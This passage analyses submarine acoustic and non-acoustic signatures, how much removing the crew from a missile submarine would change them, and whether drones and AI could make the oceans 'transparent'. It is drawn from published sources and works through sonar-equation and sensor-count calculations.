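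Sound is a submarine's most important signature because it carries far through seawater, while light and radio waves soon fade. Active sonar gives away whoever uses it, so an attack submarine following a missile submarine in secret has to use passive sonar, which only listens. Miasnikov (1994), in *Can Russian Strategic Submarines Survive at Sea?*, considered this kind of secret pursuit the most immediate threat to Russia's missile submarines.

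### Where the sound comes from

The propulsor, either a propeller or a ducted rotor called a pump-jet, makes sound as its blades cut through the uneven flow behind the hull. Its tones have frequencies of 0.1 to 10 hertz, mostly too low for people to hear. Seawater absorbs so little sound at these frequencies that the tones can carry for thousands of kilometres, according to Miasnikov's *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*. If the blades turn too fast for the depth, the pressure on them drops until the water boils into bubbles, which then collapse noisily. Crews avoid this effect, called cavitation, by going slowly or staying deep.

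A submarine's reactor coolant pumps, turbines, gears and generators all vibrate at steady frequencies. The vibration passes through mounts and pipes to the hull, which radiates it into the sea as sound. Each steady tone appears on a sonar display as a narrow line, called a tonal. The most characteristic one comes from the electric generators, at 60 hertz on American submarines and 50 on Russian ones. Each boat has a unique set of lines, so an enemy who has recorded them before may be able to identify the boat.

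Auxiliary machines such as fans, air compressors and chilled-water pumps also add lines. Barber (2011), an acoustics engineer, lists pumps connected to the sea as a separate source of noise. A rubber mount under such a pump keeps vibration out of the deck, but sound can still travel out through the water in the pipe.

Water flowing over the hull also makes noise, and so do short events that engineers call transients. Papangelopoulos, who writes about naval technology, gives the examples of moving the rudder, opening a torpedo tube door and changing depth. A transient may last only a second or two, but it can help an enemy work out that a faint noise comes from a submarine.

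The main source of noise depends on the submarine's speed. At about 4 knots, with as few machines running as possible, it is the propeller and the power plant. Miasnikov puts the usual upper limit on patrol at about 8 knots, where a boat is 5 to 10 decibels louder than at 4 knots. An increase of three decibels means about twice the sound power, and ten decibels means ten times. In transit at about 15 knots, flow noise is the main source, and the boat is 15 to 20 decibels louder than at its quietest. Miasnikov assumes that flow noise rises with the sixth power of speed, so doubling the speed adds 18 decibels. Papangelopoulos uses the fifth power, which adds 15. The difference hardly matters for a missile submarine, because it patrols slowly enough that its machinery and propulsor make more noise than the flow.

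With or without a crew, a nuclear submarine cannot switch off its main source of machinery noise, because the reactor keeps working even when a battery runs the motor. Miasnikov assumes that a nuclear missile submarine in its quietest state is 10 decibels louder than a diesel boat of the same age, partly because of this noise and partly because nuclear boats are larger.

### The sonar equation

Whether a listener can detect a submarine depends on how much the sound weakens on the way. The passive sonar equation gives the greatest weakening at which detection is still possible:

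*TL* = *SL* − *NL* + *AG* − *DT*

All the terms are in decibels:

- *TL*, the transmission loss, is the drop in the sound's intensity between the submarine and the listener.
- *SL*, the source level, is the intensity of the submarine's sound one metre away, in a band of frequencies one hertz wide.
- *NL*, the noise level, is the background noise where the listener is, from wind, waves and distant ships.
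- *AG*, the array gain, is the improvement from combining many underwater microphones, or hydrophones, instead of using one. For *N* hydrophones it is at best 10 log₁₀ *N*.
- *DT*, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must stand above the noise for a chosen chance of detection and a chosen rate of false alarms. It can be negative, because averaging over many minutes brings out a steady tone that is weaker than the noise around it.

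Miasnikov applied the equation to three model submarines, because navies keep the real source levels secret. At 30 hertz he gave a "noisy" boat 140 decibels, a "quiet" one 120 and a "very quiet" one 100, relative to a pressure of one micropascal. He imagined an attack submarine listening for them while towing a long line of hydrophones through a calm, deep ocean. The background noise is 55 decibels, the array gain is 12, and the detection threshold after about 17 minutes of averaging is −14. He also subtracted 5 decibels because the listener never knows the conditions exactly. The very quiet boat's sound can weaken by 100 − 55 + 12 + 14 − 5 = 66 decibels and still be detected.

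Near the source, sound spreads spherically and its intensity falls with the square of the distance. The transmission loss in decibels is therefore *TL* = 20 log₁₀ *R*, where *R* is the range in metres, so a loss of 66 decibels corresponds to 2,000 metres. Even that range is optimistic, because a listener can hardly get the best array gain and the best threshold at the same time. More realistic values reduce it to between about 560 and 1,000 metres.

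Farther out, layers of water at different temperatures can trap the sound, and in shallow water the surface and seabed can too. The sound then spreads as a cylinder, and the loss rises only as 10 log₁₀ *R*. This makes louder submarines much easier to detect. Miasnikov estimated that a listener might detect a quiet boat at 10 to 20 kilometres if both were in a layer near the surface that conducts sound well, but at only one to three kilometres if both were below it. He put the realistic range for a noisy boat in the deep ocean at several hundred kilometres.

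Sonar has improved since 1994, but submarines have also become quieter. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, judges that passive detection ranges are shrinking for all submarines, despite better signal processing. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine, HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic.

### What would leave with the crew

The table sorts a nuclear submarine's signatures by what would happen to them if nobody were aboard.

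| Without a crew | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Vanish | Footsteps, dropped tools, slammed doors, cooking and washing, discharge of sewage and rubbish, discharge of carbon dioxide from the crew's breath |
| Shrink | Ventilation, cooling, fresh-water plant, air machinery |
| Stay | Propulsor, reactor pumps, turbines, generators, rudder and hydroplanes, flow noise, wake, magnetism, reactor heat |

The sounds that disappear without a crew are mostly transients, brief noises such as a dropped spanner. Averaging sonar data over a long period brings out steady tones but does little to reveal transients, so they matter mainly when an enemy is already close. A crew can suppress many of them when necessary by stopping repairs, closing the galley and keeping rubbish aboard. An uncrewed boat would have no rubbish to discharge, and its quiet routines would not depend on people remembering them.

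Ventilation belongs in the middle group because machines need moving air too. *Sound Intensity Measurements of Fans in Submarines* (Clampton, 1993) identifies fans as a major source of airborne noise inside a submarine. Some fans keep the air breathable, while others cool machinery spaces and electronics or clear fumes. An uncrewed boat could do without the first kind and run fewer of the others.

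Clampton was concerned with the sailors' hearing and sleep, so he measured fan noise in the compartments. His measurements do not show how much of it reaches the sea. With a single silencer, one fan would have produced 95 decibels in a machinery space, above the target of 85, and a second silencer brought it down to 83. These figures cannot be compared with levels in water, because decibels in air use a different reference pressure. The designer of a submarine without a crew might leave out the second silencer to save some space, but would first have to check that the extra noise did not get through the hull.

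The boat could also do without some of the pumps and compressors in its air and water plants, but it would still need compressed air to empty its ballast tanks.

All the signatures in the last row would remain because the submarine would still have to push a hull full of missiles through the water. A shorter hull would reduce some of them slightly, and the turbine generators could run at lower power because the submarine would use less electricity. But the machinery that produces the most characteristic tones would still be there.

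### How many decibels the crew is worth

Navies do not publish the crew's share of a missile submarine's sound. Suppose that machinery serving the crew made 30 per cent of the sound power the boat radiates. Removing it would lower the sound level by about 1.5 decibels (10 log₁₀ 0.7 ≈ −1.5). Under spherical spreading, detection range varies with the square root of the power, so it would fall by about 16 per cent (1 − √0.7 ≈ 0.16). The area within which a listener could detect the boat would fall by 30 per cent.

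The next table gives the same calculation for other shares. Its last column is for cylindrical spreading, where the range falls in direct proportion to the power.

| Crew's share of radiated sound | Drop in level (dB) | Cut in range, spherical | Cut in area, spherical | Cut in range, cylindrical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1 | 1.5% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 16% | 30% | 30% |
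| 50% | 3.0 | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 68% | 90% | 90% |

How much this would hamper an enemy depends on how the enemy searches. With a 30 per cent share and spherical spreading, a navy would need about 43 per cent more fixed hydrophones to cover a stretch of sea, because the number needed depends on the area each one covers. A hunting submarine would need only about 20 per cent longer to search the same water, because the width of the strip it sweeps depends on the detection range.

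The 30 per cent in this example is illustrative. It happens to match Pawling's estimate of the crew's share of the hotel load, but the crew's share of the electrical power need not equal its share of the sound. An oven can draw several kilowatts in near silence, while a small pump with a worn bearing may be one of the loudest things aboard. The 30-hertz tone of Miasnikov's very quiet submarine carries less than a ten-millionth of a watt of sound, while the crew's equipment on a large boat might draw 600 kilowatts of electricity. Almost none of that electricity becomes sound in the sea, and the fraction that does depends on how well engineers have balanced each machine and isolated it from the hull.

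A share of the total sound can also mislead, because sonar operators look for individual tones. For example, a ventilation fan might produce the loudest tone, at 105 decibels, and a generator the next loudest, at 100 decibels and a similar frequency. Removing the fan would then lower the loudest tone by 5 decibels and cut the detection range by 44 per cent. If the fan were at 95 decibels instead, removing it would not change the detection range, because the generator would still be just as loud. A navy with an unusually loud fan could in any case fit a quieter one without removing the crew.

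A drop of 1.5 decibels does little to hide a submarine that is already very quiet. If an enemy can detect it at 560 to 1,000 metres, the drop shortens that range by only 90 to 160 metres. For a louder boat detectable at 20 kilometres, it would shorten the range by more than three kilometres. But boats are usually loud because of their propellers, gears and turbines, so the crew's share of their sound is probably smaller. A state with noisy submarines would do better to spend its money on more precise gears. Miasnikov cites specialists who found that cutting the error in gear teeth from a tenth of a millimetre to a hundredth lowered a submarine's noise by 30 to 40 decibels.

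Slowing down also achieves more. Miasnikov estimates that going from 8 knots to 4 and shutting down unneeded machines reduces noise by 5 to 10 decibels, which would cut the detection range by 44 to 68 per cent under spherical spreading. A crewed boat can do this whenever its captain chooses. Transmission loss in the sea also varies by far more than 1.5 decibels. Stefanick reports measurements off Hainan in which it changed by 20 to 30 decibels with a small change of direction.

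### How a crew keeps its boat quiet

A submarine gets noisier with age as bearings wear, shafts go out of balance and rubber hardens. Miasnikov reports specialists' opinion that a boat's noise rises by about 5 decibels on average over its service life, even with a crew and a dockyard maintaining it. If sound spreads spherically, an increase of that size lets an enemy detect the boat from 78 per cent farther away.

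The US Navy's *Submarine Noise Reduction*, an undated manual that covers the Ohio class among others, describes how sailors check a submarine for noise. A senior officer on each boat is in charge of noise reduction and chairs a board that meets at least monthly at sea. When the submarine dives after a stay in port, the sonar team listens through hydrophones on the boat's hull while it speeds up in steps of five knots. The team then listens at slow speed while others move the rudder, hydroplanes and masts one at a time. After that, a sonar supervisor listens for unusual noises at least once a watch. Sailors or a shore team measure the vibration of selected machines every two weeks and make a full survey every three months.

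When the rudder or a hydroplane makes a noise, the crew fills in a questionnaire on whether it clanks, thuds, groans, squeals or chatters, and at what point in the movement the noise occurs. Sailors then grease the bearings one at a time, moving the rudder or plane and listening for a change.

Software could do some of this better than people. It could listen through every hydrophone continuously instead of once a watch, and compare each machine's vibration with last week's. If a pump became noisy, the software could switch to a spare. On some submarines, the crew can already grease certain bearings from a distance, and a motor could do that work. But software could not tighten a clamp, replace a torn rubber mount or pull out a box that had slipped behind a pipe, unless designers gave it a robot that could reach every part of the boat.

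Many of these faults would not arise without people. Quiet machines sit on rubber mounts, and anything rigid that bridges the gap between a machine and the hull lets vibration bypass the rubber, which engineers call a sound short. According to the US Navy, the most common preventable noises come from sound shorts due to bad stowage and from loose equipment on the outside of the hull. The crew's belongings and stores can cause sound shorts. The US Navy's *Ship's Silencing Program*, a training sheet for surface ships, also warns sailors not to paint over the mounts. A submarine without a crew would carry no personal belongings or stores for them, and nobody aboard could paint over the mounts.

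A crew cannot fix everything either. For example, it cannot reach a loose plate on the outside of the hull without surfacing, so an uncrewed boat would be no worse off with that fault. On the Ohio class, specialists from outside the crew inspect the whole system of mounts every five years. An uncrewed fleet could keep that arrangement and add longer inspections between patrols.

Crewed and uncrewed boats would differ in whether faults that begin inside the hull could be repaired during a patrol. A crew that hears a loose pipe on the tenth day can clamp it that afternoon. On a 180-day patrol, an uncrewed boat would keep making the noise for another 170 days or have to come home early. If removing the crew made the boat 1.5 decibels quieter and the fault then made it 5 decibels louder, an enemy could detect it from about 50 per cent farther away than a crewed boat whose sailors had fixed the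 fault.

### Less room for quieting

One of the main attractions of removing the crew is a smaller hull, but a smaller hull is harder to quiet, as it was on the Alfa. Stefanick makes the same point about underwater drones, which are hard to make quieter without making them larger. A larger drone meets more resistance from the water and runs out of energy sooner. A reactor would solve the energy problem but add noise from its pumps and turbines. He argues that a nuclear-powered drone would need all the quieting features of the best modern submarines, which would push its size and cost towards those of a crewed attack submarine.

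An uncrewed missile submarine would need to be at least as quiet as a drone that hunts submarines. Its designers could use the space freed by removing the crew to shorten the hull or to thicken the sound isolation. If they used all of it for quieting, the submarine might well become harder to hear, but the navy would lose the saving from a shorter hull.

### Magnetism, heat and the wake

A submarine also leaves traces other than sound. *Small Submarine Basing of MX* lists magnetic and electric disturbances, heat, waves and changes in temperature and saltiness in the wake, chemical waste, corrosion products, elements in seawater that the reactor has made radioactive, and the glow of disturbed plankton. A submarine without a crew would still leave most of these, though some of the chemical waste comes from people.

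A submarine's steel distorts the earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect the distortion at about 1,000 metres. Stefanick notes that the effect weakens with the cube of the distance. If magnetism falls in proportion to volume, a hull with 7.5 to 15 per cent less volume would therefore shorten that range by only about 25 to 55 metres. Some developers claim that new quantum sensors could reach six kilometres, but Stefanick replies that decoys would easily fool such sensitive instruments. Electric fields fade even faster with distance, and background noise hides them beyond tens of metres.

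Removing the crew would somewhat reduce the reactor's heat. If a boat on a slow patrol uses two megawatts for its hotel load and one for propulsion, saving 600 kilowatts would cut the reactor's output by a fifth. But the heat leaves only a faint trace even with a crew aboard. If the reactor releases 12 megawatts of heat into the sea at 5 knots, and the heat mixes through a wake as wide as a Columbia's hull, the water would warm by less than a hundredth of a degree.

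The wake comes from the hull's movement, so it would be much the same with nobody inside. The Soviet Union put unusual effort into detecting wakes because its poor electronics made its sonar weak, according to GeoGarage (2017). The Soviets tested their wake detector, known by the Russian initials SOKS, at sea in 1969 on the attack submarine K-14. *Western & Russian Submarine Wake Detection Sensors* (2019) identifies the spikes on the fin of a Russian Akula-class attack submarine as probable wake sensors, and suggests the newer Yasen class may have them too.

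How well SOKS works is unclear. IBTimes UK credits it with helping a Soviet submarine follow an American one for six days without the Americans noticing. But that account does not show how the Soviet crew first found the American boat, and following a fresh wake is much easier than finding one in the open ocean. According to a 1974 American intelligence report quoted by GeoGarage, methods other than sonar were unlikely to detect submarines at long range. A declassified CIA report mentions circumstantial evidence that some Soviet aircraft had an infrared wake detector. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) notes that censors blacked out several pages in that part of the report, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence.

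Wakes can also disturb the surface enough for radar to detect them. In 1978 the American satellite Seasat produced radar images that showed the shape of the seabed and unexpectedly narrow wakes behind ships. *Soviet oceanographic synthetic aperture radar (SAR) research* describes how these images set off years of research and argument about finding submarines from space. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar can reliably track a missile submarine that stays deep and slow. A submarine's speed and depth affect its exposure to radar far more than whether it carries a crew.

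### Whether a crew forces a submarine to come shallow

A submarine is easier to find near the surface. Radar can pick up its masts, aircraft may see its hull in clear water, and its propeller cavitates at lower speeds because the pressure is lower. If a submarine had to come up regularly to get fresh air for its crew, removing the crew would eliminate a serious weakness by letting it stay deep.

A nuclear submarine does not have to come up for air for its crew, because its air plant keeps the air breathable for the whole patrol. A diesel submarine comes up to draw in air, but mainly for its engines. Papangelopoulos says that a modern one typically runs its engines for 15 minutes every 12 hours to keep its battery full. An uncrewed diesel vehicle also has to draw in air to run its engines and recharge.

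A crew makes a diesel boat come up for longer, because the crew's equipment uses electricity. The small missile submarine of 1981 would have run its engines for about two and a half hours a day. If the hotel load took half of its power and the crew accounted for 30 per cent of that load, removing the crew would have saved a little over 20 minutes a day, though it would save no time on a nuclear boat.

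Emergencies are another exception. Smoke or toxic fumes may force a crew to take in fresh air, and a captain may surface so that a helicopter can evacuate a dangerously ill sailor. An uncrewed boat would avoid both. Such events are too rare to determine how a navy designs its submarines, but even one could expose the only boat a state has on patrol.

Submarines more often come shallow to communicate and check their position, but the 1981 plan shows that they can sometimes do both while staying deep. The boats would have received orders through a long trailing wire or a buoy, and could have fixed their position from sound beacons on the seabed instead of satellites. To reply or receive large amounts of data, they would have raised a mast with a five-inch dish, whose narrow radio beam would have been hard for an enemy to intercept. All of this equipment would work equally well on an uncrewed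 boat.

An uncrewed boat might have to use its mast more often, though. A captain can decide alone what to do about a failing pump or an unidentified ship and tell headquarters after the patrol. If software cannot be trusted with such decisions, someone ashore will have to make them, and headquarters may also want regular reports confirming that the boat still works. Even one report a week would mean ten transmissions on a 75-day patrol, whereas a crewed missile submarine might make none.

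## Searching for missile submarines with drones and AI

The main military reason to want a different kind of missile submarine is the fear that an enemy will learn to find existing ones. Some analysts expect cheap sensors, drones and machine learning to make the oceans "transparent", meaning that submarines could no longer hide by staying deep and quiet.

### Who expects transparent oceans

In 2020 Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University asked in *Transparent Oceans?* whether science would expose missile submarines by the 2050s. They warned that countering new detection methods may prove impossible. In The Conversation's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s*, the team writes that scientists are learning to detect all the traces a submarine leaves in the water, as well as its magnetism and radiation. They say the submarine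 could therefore become obsolete, as the battleship did. David Stupples, a British professor of electronic systems, expects the oceans to become transparent as early as the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times. He compares this to the way radar exposed aircraft.

Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, imagines AI coordinating swarms of drones that find and follow missile submarines. She treats this as inevitable, but concedes that the drones would need better power supplies and more sensitive sonar, and that sending data from deep water in real time is still a long way off.

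In 2012 Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then head of the US Navy, warned that growing computing power would make stealth harder to maintain. *Minimum Deterrence*, a 2014 paper on American nuclear forces, quotes his warning and adds that the navy's next missile submarines will serve until about 2080, and that nobody can credibly predict detection technology that far ahead.

Recent technical reviews are more reassuring. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Both contradict Stupples, but neither can rule out a breakthrough late in the life of a submarine ordered today.

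### The steps of a hunt

To destroy a missile submarine, an attacker has to complete a chain of steps, which Horowitz and colleagues describe roughly as follows:

1. Detect the boat, by keeping sensors where it is likely to be and picking out its signal from the noise.
2. Classify it as a missile submarine, and not a whale, a trawler or a decoy.
3. Locate it closely enough to aim a weapon.
4. Keep track of it until a ship, aircraft or submarine with a weapon comes within range.
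5. Strike it before it can fire its missiles.

The first step depends partly on luck, because the target moves and may slip into water that the searcher has already covered. In the simplest model, the chance of having found the boat after a time *t* is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the time the searcher needs to cover the whole area once. Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes three times *T*, and 99 per cent takes 4.6 times.

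False alarms slow the search further. Software that listens to a large area must judge thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If it is too sensitive, it swamps operators with false contacts, but making it less sensitive raises the chance of missing the submarine. Tracking software can also join several false contacts into a convincing path for a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software loses its targets even with unlimited computing power. Machine learning can raise that limit by distinguishing sounds better, but it cannot recover a signal the sensor never picked up.

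An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation has to complete all five steps of the chain against every boat at nearly the same time, since the first sinking would alert the rest. Suppose that eight American boats are at sea and each step has a 90 per cent chance of success. The attacker then has a 59 per cent chance of destroying any one boat, but only a 1.5 per cent chance of destroying all eight. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all eight, each step would have to succeed 99.7 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the boats' fates are independent, so it understates the attacker's chances if one discovery exposes the whole class.

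Anti-submarine forces can succeed with much less in a conventional war than in a disarming strike. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued at a conference in April 2026 that they do not have to damage or destroy enemy submarines to succeed (Shephard Media's *Subsea surveillance* (2026)). New sensors may therefore be well worth buying for conventional naval war but of little use for a disarming strike.

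### What limits the drones

Horowitz and colleagues think that the transparent-ocean argument overrates cheap drones. A cheap drone is small and has little room for sensors and batteries, so its detection range is short and another drone has to take over when its battery runs down. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature can stay out far longer but are too slow to follow a submarine. The paper cites Rear Admiral Charles Richard of the US Navy on the physical difficulty of sensing under water. In 2016 he called the transparent ocean a mirage.

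The drones also have to share what they hear. Messages travel slowly under water, and only over short distances. Bruce Jones, the Brookings analyst, likewise told O'Connor that basic physics limits the range, speed and amount of communication with an underwater drone. A relay on the surface or in the air can extend a drone's reach, but an enemy can jam it. Even a short delay may let the submarine get away. If an aircraft arrives three hours after the last contact with a submarine moving at five knots, it has to search about 2,400 square kilometres.

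The defender can also interfere at every step, by using quieter boats, jamming, decoys and evasive manoeuvres, or by destroying the sensors. Baker replies that drones are cheap enough that their makers can adapt faster than the builders of crewed submarines.

Some of the objections from 2019 have weakened. Horowitz and his co-authors doubted that anyone could control so many drones reliably, but software has improved greatly since then. Their objections about range, batteries and data links concern physical limits, where progress has been slower.

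### How many sensors an ocean would need

Stefanick puts the area open to American missile submarines at tens of millions of square kilometres. The estimate here assumes 30 million. If each sensor detects a submarine within *r* kilometres, the number needed to cover an area *A* without gaps is about

*N* = *A* / (2.6 *r*²)

The factor is 2.6 and not π because the circles have to overlap.

A range of three kilometres is generous for a cheap drone. Stefanick reports a Chinese study's calculation that an American warship's long towed array would detect a slow-moving Chinese submarine at one to six kilometres, and American missile submarines are probably quieter. At three kilometres, the ocean would need about 1.3 million sensors. If a third of the drones were always travelling or recharging, the fleet would need 1.9 million. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost about $190 billion, not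 including communications, support ships or replacements.

The table gives the number of sensors for other ranges and for two smaller areas. The Barents Sea, where Russia protects some of its missile submarines, covers about 1.4 million square kilometres. The last column is for a single line of sensors across a strait 250 kilometres wide.

| Detection range | Open ocean, 30 million km² | Barents Sea | Line across a 250 km strait |
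|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 11.5 million | 540,000 | 125 |
| 3 km | 1.3 million | 60,000 | 42 |
| 10 km | 115,000 | 5,400 | 13 |
| 30 km | 13,000 | 600 | 5 |

Better software would reduce the number of sensors needed. If machine learning let a sensor detect a signal three decibels weaker, and sound spread spherically, the attacker would need half as many sensors. An improvement of ten decibels would cut the number to a tenth, but the open ocean would still require about 130,000.

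An attacker does not need full coverage to detect a submarine occasionally. If the same ocean held only 1,000 fixed sensors, each with a range of three kilometres, a boat moving at five knots would pass one about every 22 days and stay in range for about half an hour. The network would very probably detect the boat at least once on a 75-day patrol. But the chance of being in contact with it at any given moment would be less than one in a thousand, and the chance of being in contact with eight boats at once would be practically zero. If each sensor also gave one false alarm a month, operators would get more than 90 false contacts for every real one.

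Such a network would be a greater danger to Britain or France, which may have only one boat at sea. An attacker could wait until the network detected that boat, then strike. The attacker would still need a weapon close by and a way to destroy the boats in port at the same time, but would not need eight contacts at once.

### Trials, models and claims

Two American exercises in 2026 tested new submarine-hunting equipment at sea. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Navy tried out AI-powered sonar for targeting submarines during Rim of the Pacific, a large multinational exercise. At the Lanternfish exercise, the company Ultra Maritime linked passive listening arrays with buoys that send out sound pulses. The company says the system detected and classified underwater drones of several sizes (TechRadar, *This company wants to stop underwater drones and even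 submarines*). Neither exercise tested whether a navy could find and keep track of all of another country's missile submarines.

Chinese researchers have tested a quantum magnetometer, an instrument that measures small changes in the earth's magnetic field, on a drone. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that tracking submarines with such instruments would take a huge network of sensors, even in an area as small as the Taiwan Strait.

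China is trying to build a network of that kind. Its "Transparent Ocean" plan has five layers: listening devices on the seabed, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI that combines their data. Chinese military writers call the AI layer the "Deep Blue Brain". Horowitz judges that the system is still in research and prototyping. He takes it seriously as a threat to American submarines near China, where the seas are narrower and Chinese bases are close, but he thinks AI is unlikely to make whole oceans transparent.

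Chinese articles, possibly published with state approval, have claimed that such a system would cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent, but this figure does not come from a trial. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, point out that the system would need many connected layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on what each target sounds like.

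Companies are also selling equipment for such networks. In May 2025 the European firm Helsing announced underwater surveillance drones that use its AI tool Lura to process their data (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones*). The American company Saildrone has designed the Spectre, an uncrewed ship with a 43-metre wing sail and a range of 8,000 nautical miles, to listen for submarines. According to New Atlas' *The silent submarine hunter that could reshape future naval warfare*, the first Spectre had yet to begin sea trials, and the shipyard says it can build five a year. At that rate, building a fleet of 1,000 would take 200 years.

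Some computer models suggest that submarines are getting harder to find. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) calculates that warming seas are shortening the range at which submarines can be heard in most of the areas it studied. Stefanick also analyses the use of satellite lasers to find submarines. A satellite moves at about 7,000 metres a second, so hitting a hull ten metres wide with three pulses would take about 2,000 pulses a second and at least two kilowatts of laser power. Clouds would block the light, and they cover 50 to 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait on average. Any other object of that size in the water would also give a false contact.

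### Straits and ports

Straits are much easier to watch than oceans. Horowitz and colleagues name only China and Britain as countries whose missile submarines must pass through chokepoints to threaten their main targets. Chinese boats must leave the seas inside the chain of islands from Japan to the Philippines before their missiles can reach all of the United States. British boats must pass north or south of Ireland to reach deep water. China can cover the same targets with mobile missiles on land, but Britain has no other nuclear weapons.

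The Miyako Strait, one of China's exits to the Pacific, is about 250 kilometres wide, and Japan and the United States already have sensors in the area. The Chinese study calculated that a large seabed array there would detect a slow submarine at distances of 5 to 63 kilometres, and a fast one at 50 to 90. A single line across the strait would therefore need between 2 and 25 arrays to detect a slow submarine. A rich navy could easily afford that, but the submarine would cross the line within hours, and the navy would then have to follow it into the open ocean. Rear Admiral John Gower, a former British submarine commander, thinks that even the British chokepoints would require a large number of sensors.

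A navy can avoid the search by waiting outside a port. Satellites can detect a submarine leaving, and an attack submarine can then follow it. The US Navy followed Soviet submarines this way. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded its Pacific Fleet, recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were and having an attack submarine behind those at sea. The Soviet boats were noisy, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

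Drones would find it hard to take over this work. Passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so a single follower has to keep changing course to work out the distance, and must therefore move faster than its target. Several drones could work out the distance together, but the messages between them might reveal their presence. The British design by Binns and colleagues, which could travel for about 80 hours at five knots on one charge, would also have to recharge about 22 times to follow a submarine through a 75-day patrol.

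The follower also risks detection, especially near the submarine's home port. A missile submarine can lead it past friendly seabed sensors, a tactic that American intelligence analysts called "delousing". If the owner's sensors would find an intruder after five days on average, and the intruder would find the missile submarine after 20, the owner has an 80 per cent chance of finding the intruder first. The chance is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the owner's rate of detection and *b* is the intruder's. Baker points out in reply that small, slow drones are much harder to hear than attack submarines, so the owner might detect them at a lower rate.

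### Whether a crew matters to the hunter

Most of these methods would work about equally well on a boat with no crew. It would make slightly less noise for passive sensors to detect. Active sonar, which Stefanick expects to become more important as submarines get quieter, relies on echoes that depend only on the hull's size, shape and coating. Lasers, radar and magnetometers would also be broadly unaffected by the lack of a crew. A navy that feared a breakthrough in any of these would gain little protection by removing the crew.

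Longer patrols might help more. A boat that spends 75 days at sea and 35 in port leaves port about 3.3 times a year. If it could stay out for 180 days, it would leave about 1.7 times a year, giving an enemy about half as many chances to detect it outside the port or in a strait. But an enemy that managed to follow it would have up to 180 days to take advantage of that. Britain already gets part of the benefit of longer patrols with crewed boats.

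An uncrewed boat might have to transmit more often than a crewed one, and it would need software to notice a follower and decide how to evade it. A captain may know that a persistent faint noise astern is more suspicious than a loud one passing by.

### Many small boats or a few large ones

The 1981 plan needed 28 small boats at sea to do the work of about five Tridents. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any one boat, it has a 59 per cent chance of destroying all five Tridents but only a 5 per cent chance of destroying all 28 small boats. A single surviving small boat would still carry four missiles with 40 warheads. An attacker that followed each boat would also need more than five times as many followers.

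Adding boats would hinder a search of the open ocean less than it would hinder trailing. In the random-search model, finding all of 28 boats at least once takes on average only 1.7 times as long as finding all of five. Extra boats would make almost no difference to a sensor network that covered the whole ocean, because its size depends on the area and not on the number of boats. The attacker would need more weapons, but no more sensors. Having many small boats is therefore good protection against trailing and chance detection, but much weaker protection if sensors could find submarines anywhere in the ocean.

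Detection also depends on the number of ports. During the Cold War, the United States operated 36 missile submarines from about half a dozen places, according to Moltz (2012), in *Submarine and Autonomous Vessel Proliferation*. It now has two bases, and Moltz warns that this makes its boats easier to track. If a navy ran a large fleet of small boats from the same two bases, an enemy could watch for all of them there.

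A navy can also make a search harder by deploying decoys, which need no missiles or reactors. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises the Surrogat, an underwater drone with a range of about 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine and lure hunters away from the real one. Outsiders do not know how well it works. Even if a good decoy cost as much as a Ghost Shark, a navy could buy more than 200 for the price of one Columbia and use them to protect the crewed submarines it already has.

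## Poseidon and Haeil, the nuclear weapons that travel underwater without a crew

Russia and North Korea have each built a large uncrewed underwater vehicle that they say can carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. Russia's Poseidon has its own reactor and could cross an ocean. North Korea's Haeil is smaller and slower, and probably runs on batteries. They are closer to an uncrewed missile submarine than any other existing vehicle, but both are designed for one-way trips.

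### What Russia has revealed

Poseidon first became public in November 2015, when the Russian channel NTV showed a page about a secret weapon called Status-6 while covering an appearance by President Vladimir Putin. American intelligence thought the leak was deliberate, according to Volný's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu*, a Czech news report. The Pentagon listed the weapon in a nuclear policy review in February 2018, and Putin announced it a month later as an answer to American missile defences, which he said would eventually make Russia's nuclear missiles worthless.

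The idea dates from the 1950s, when Soviet engineers designed a giant nuclear torpedo, the T-15, to attack American naval bases. They could not fit a reactor into it, which limited its range to about 30 kilometres, according to Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later suggested a nuclear-powered version, but Soviet naval leaders rejected it.

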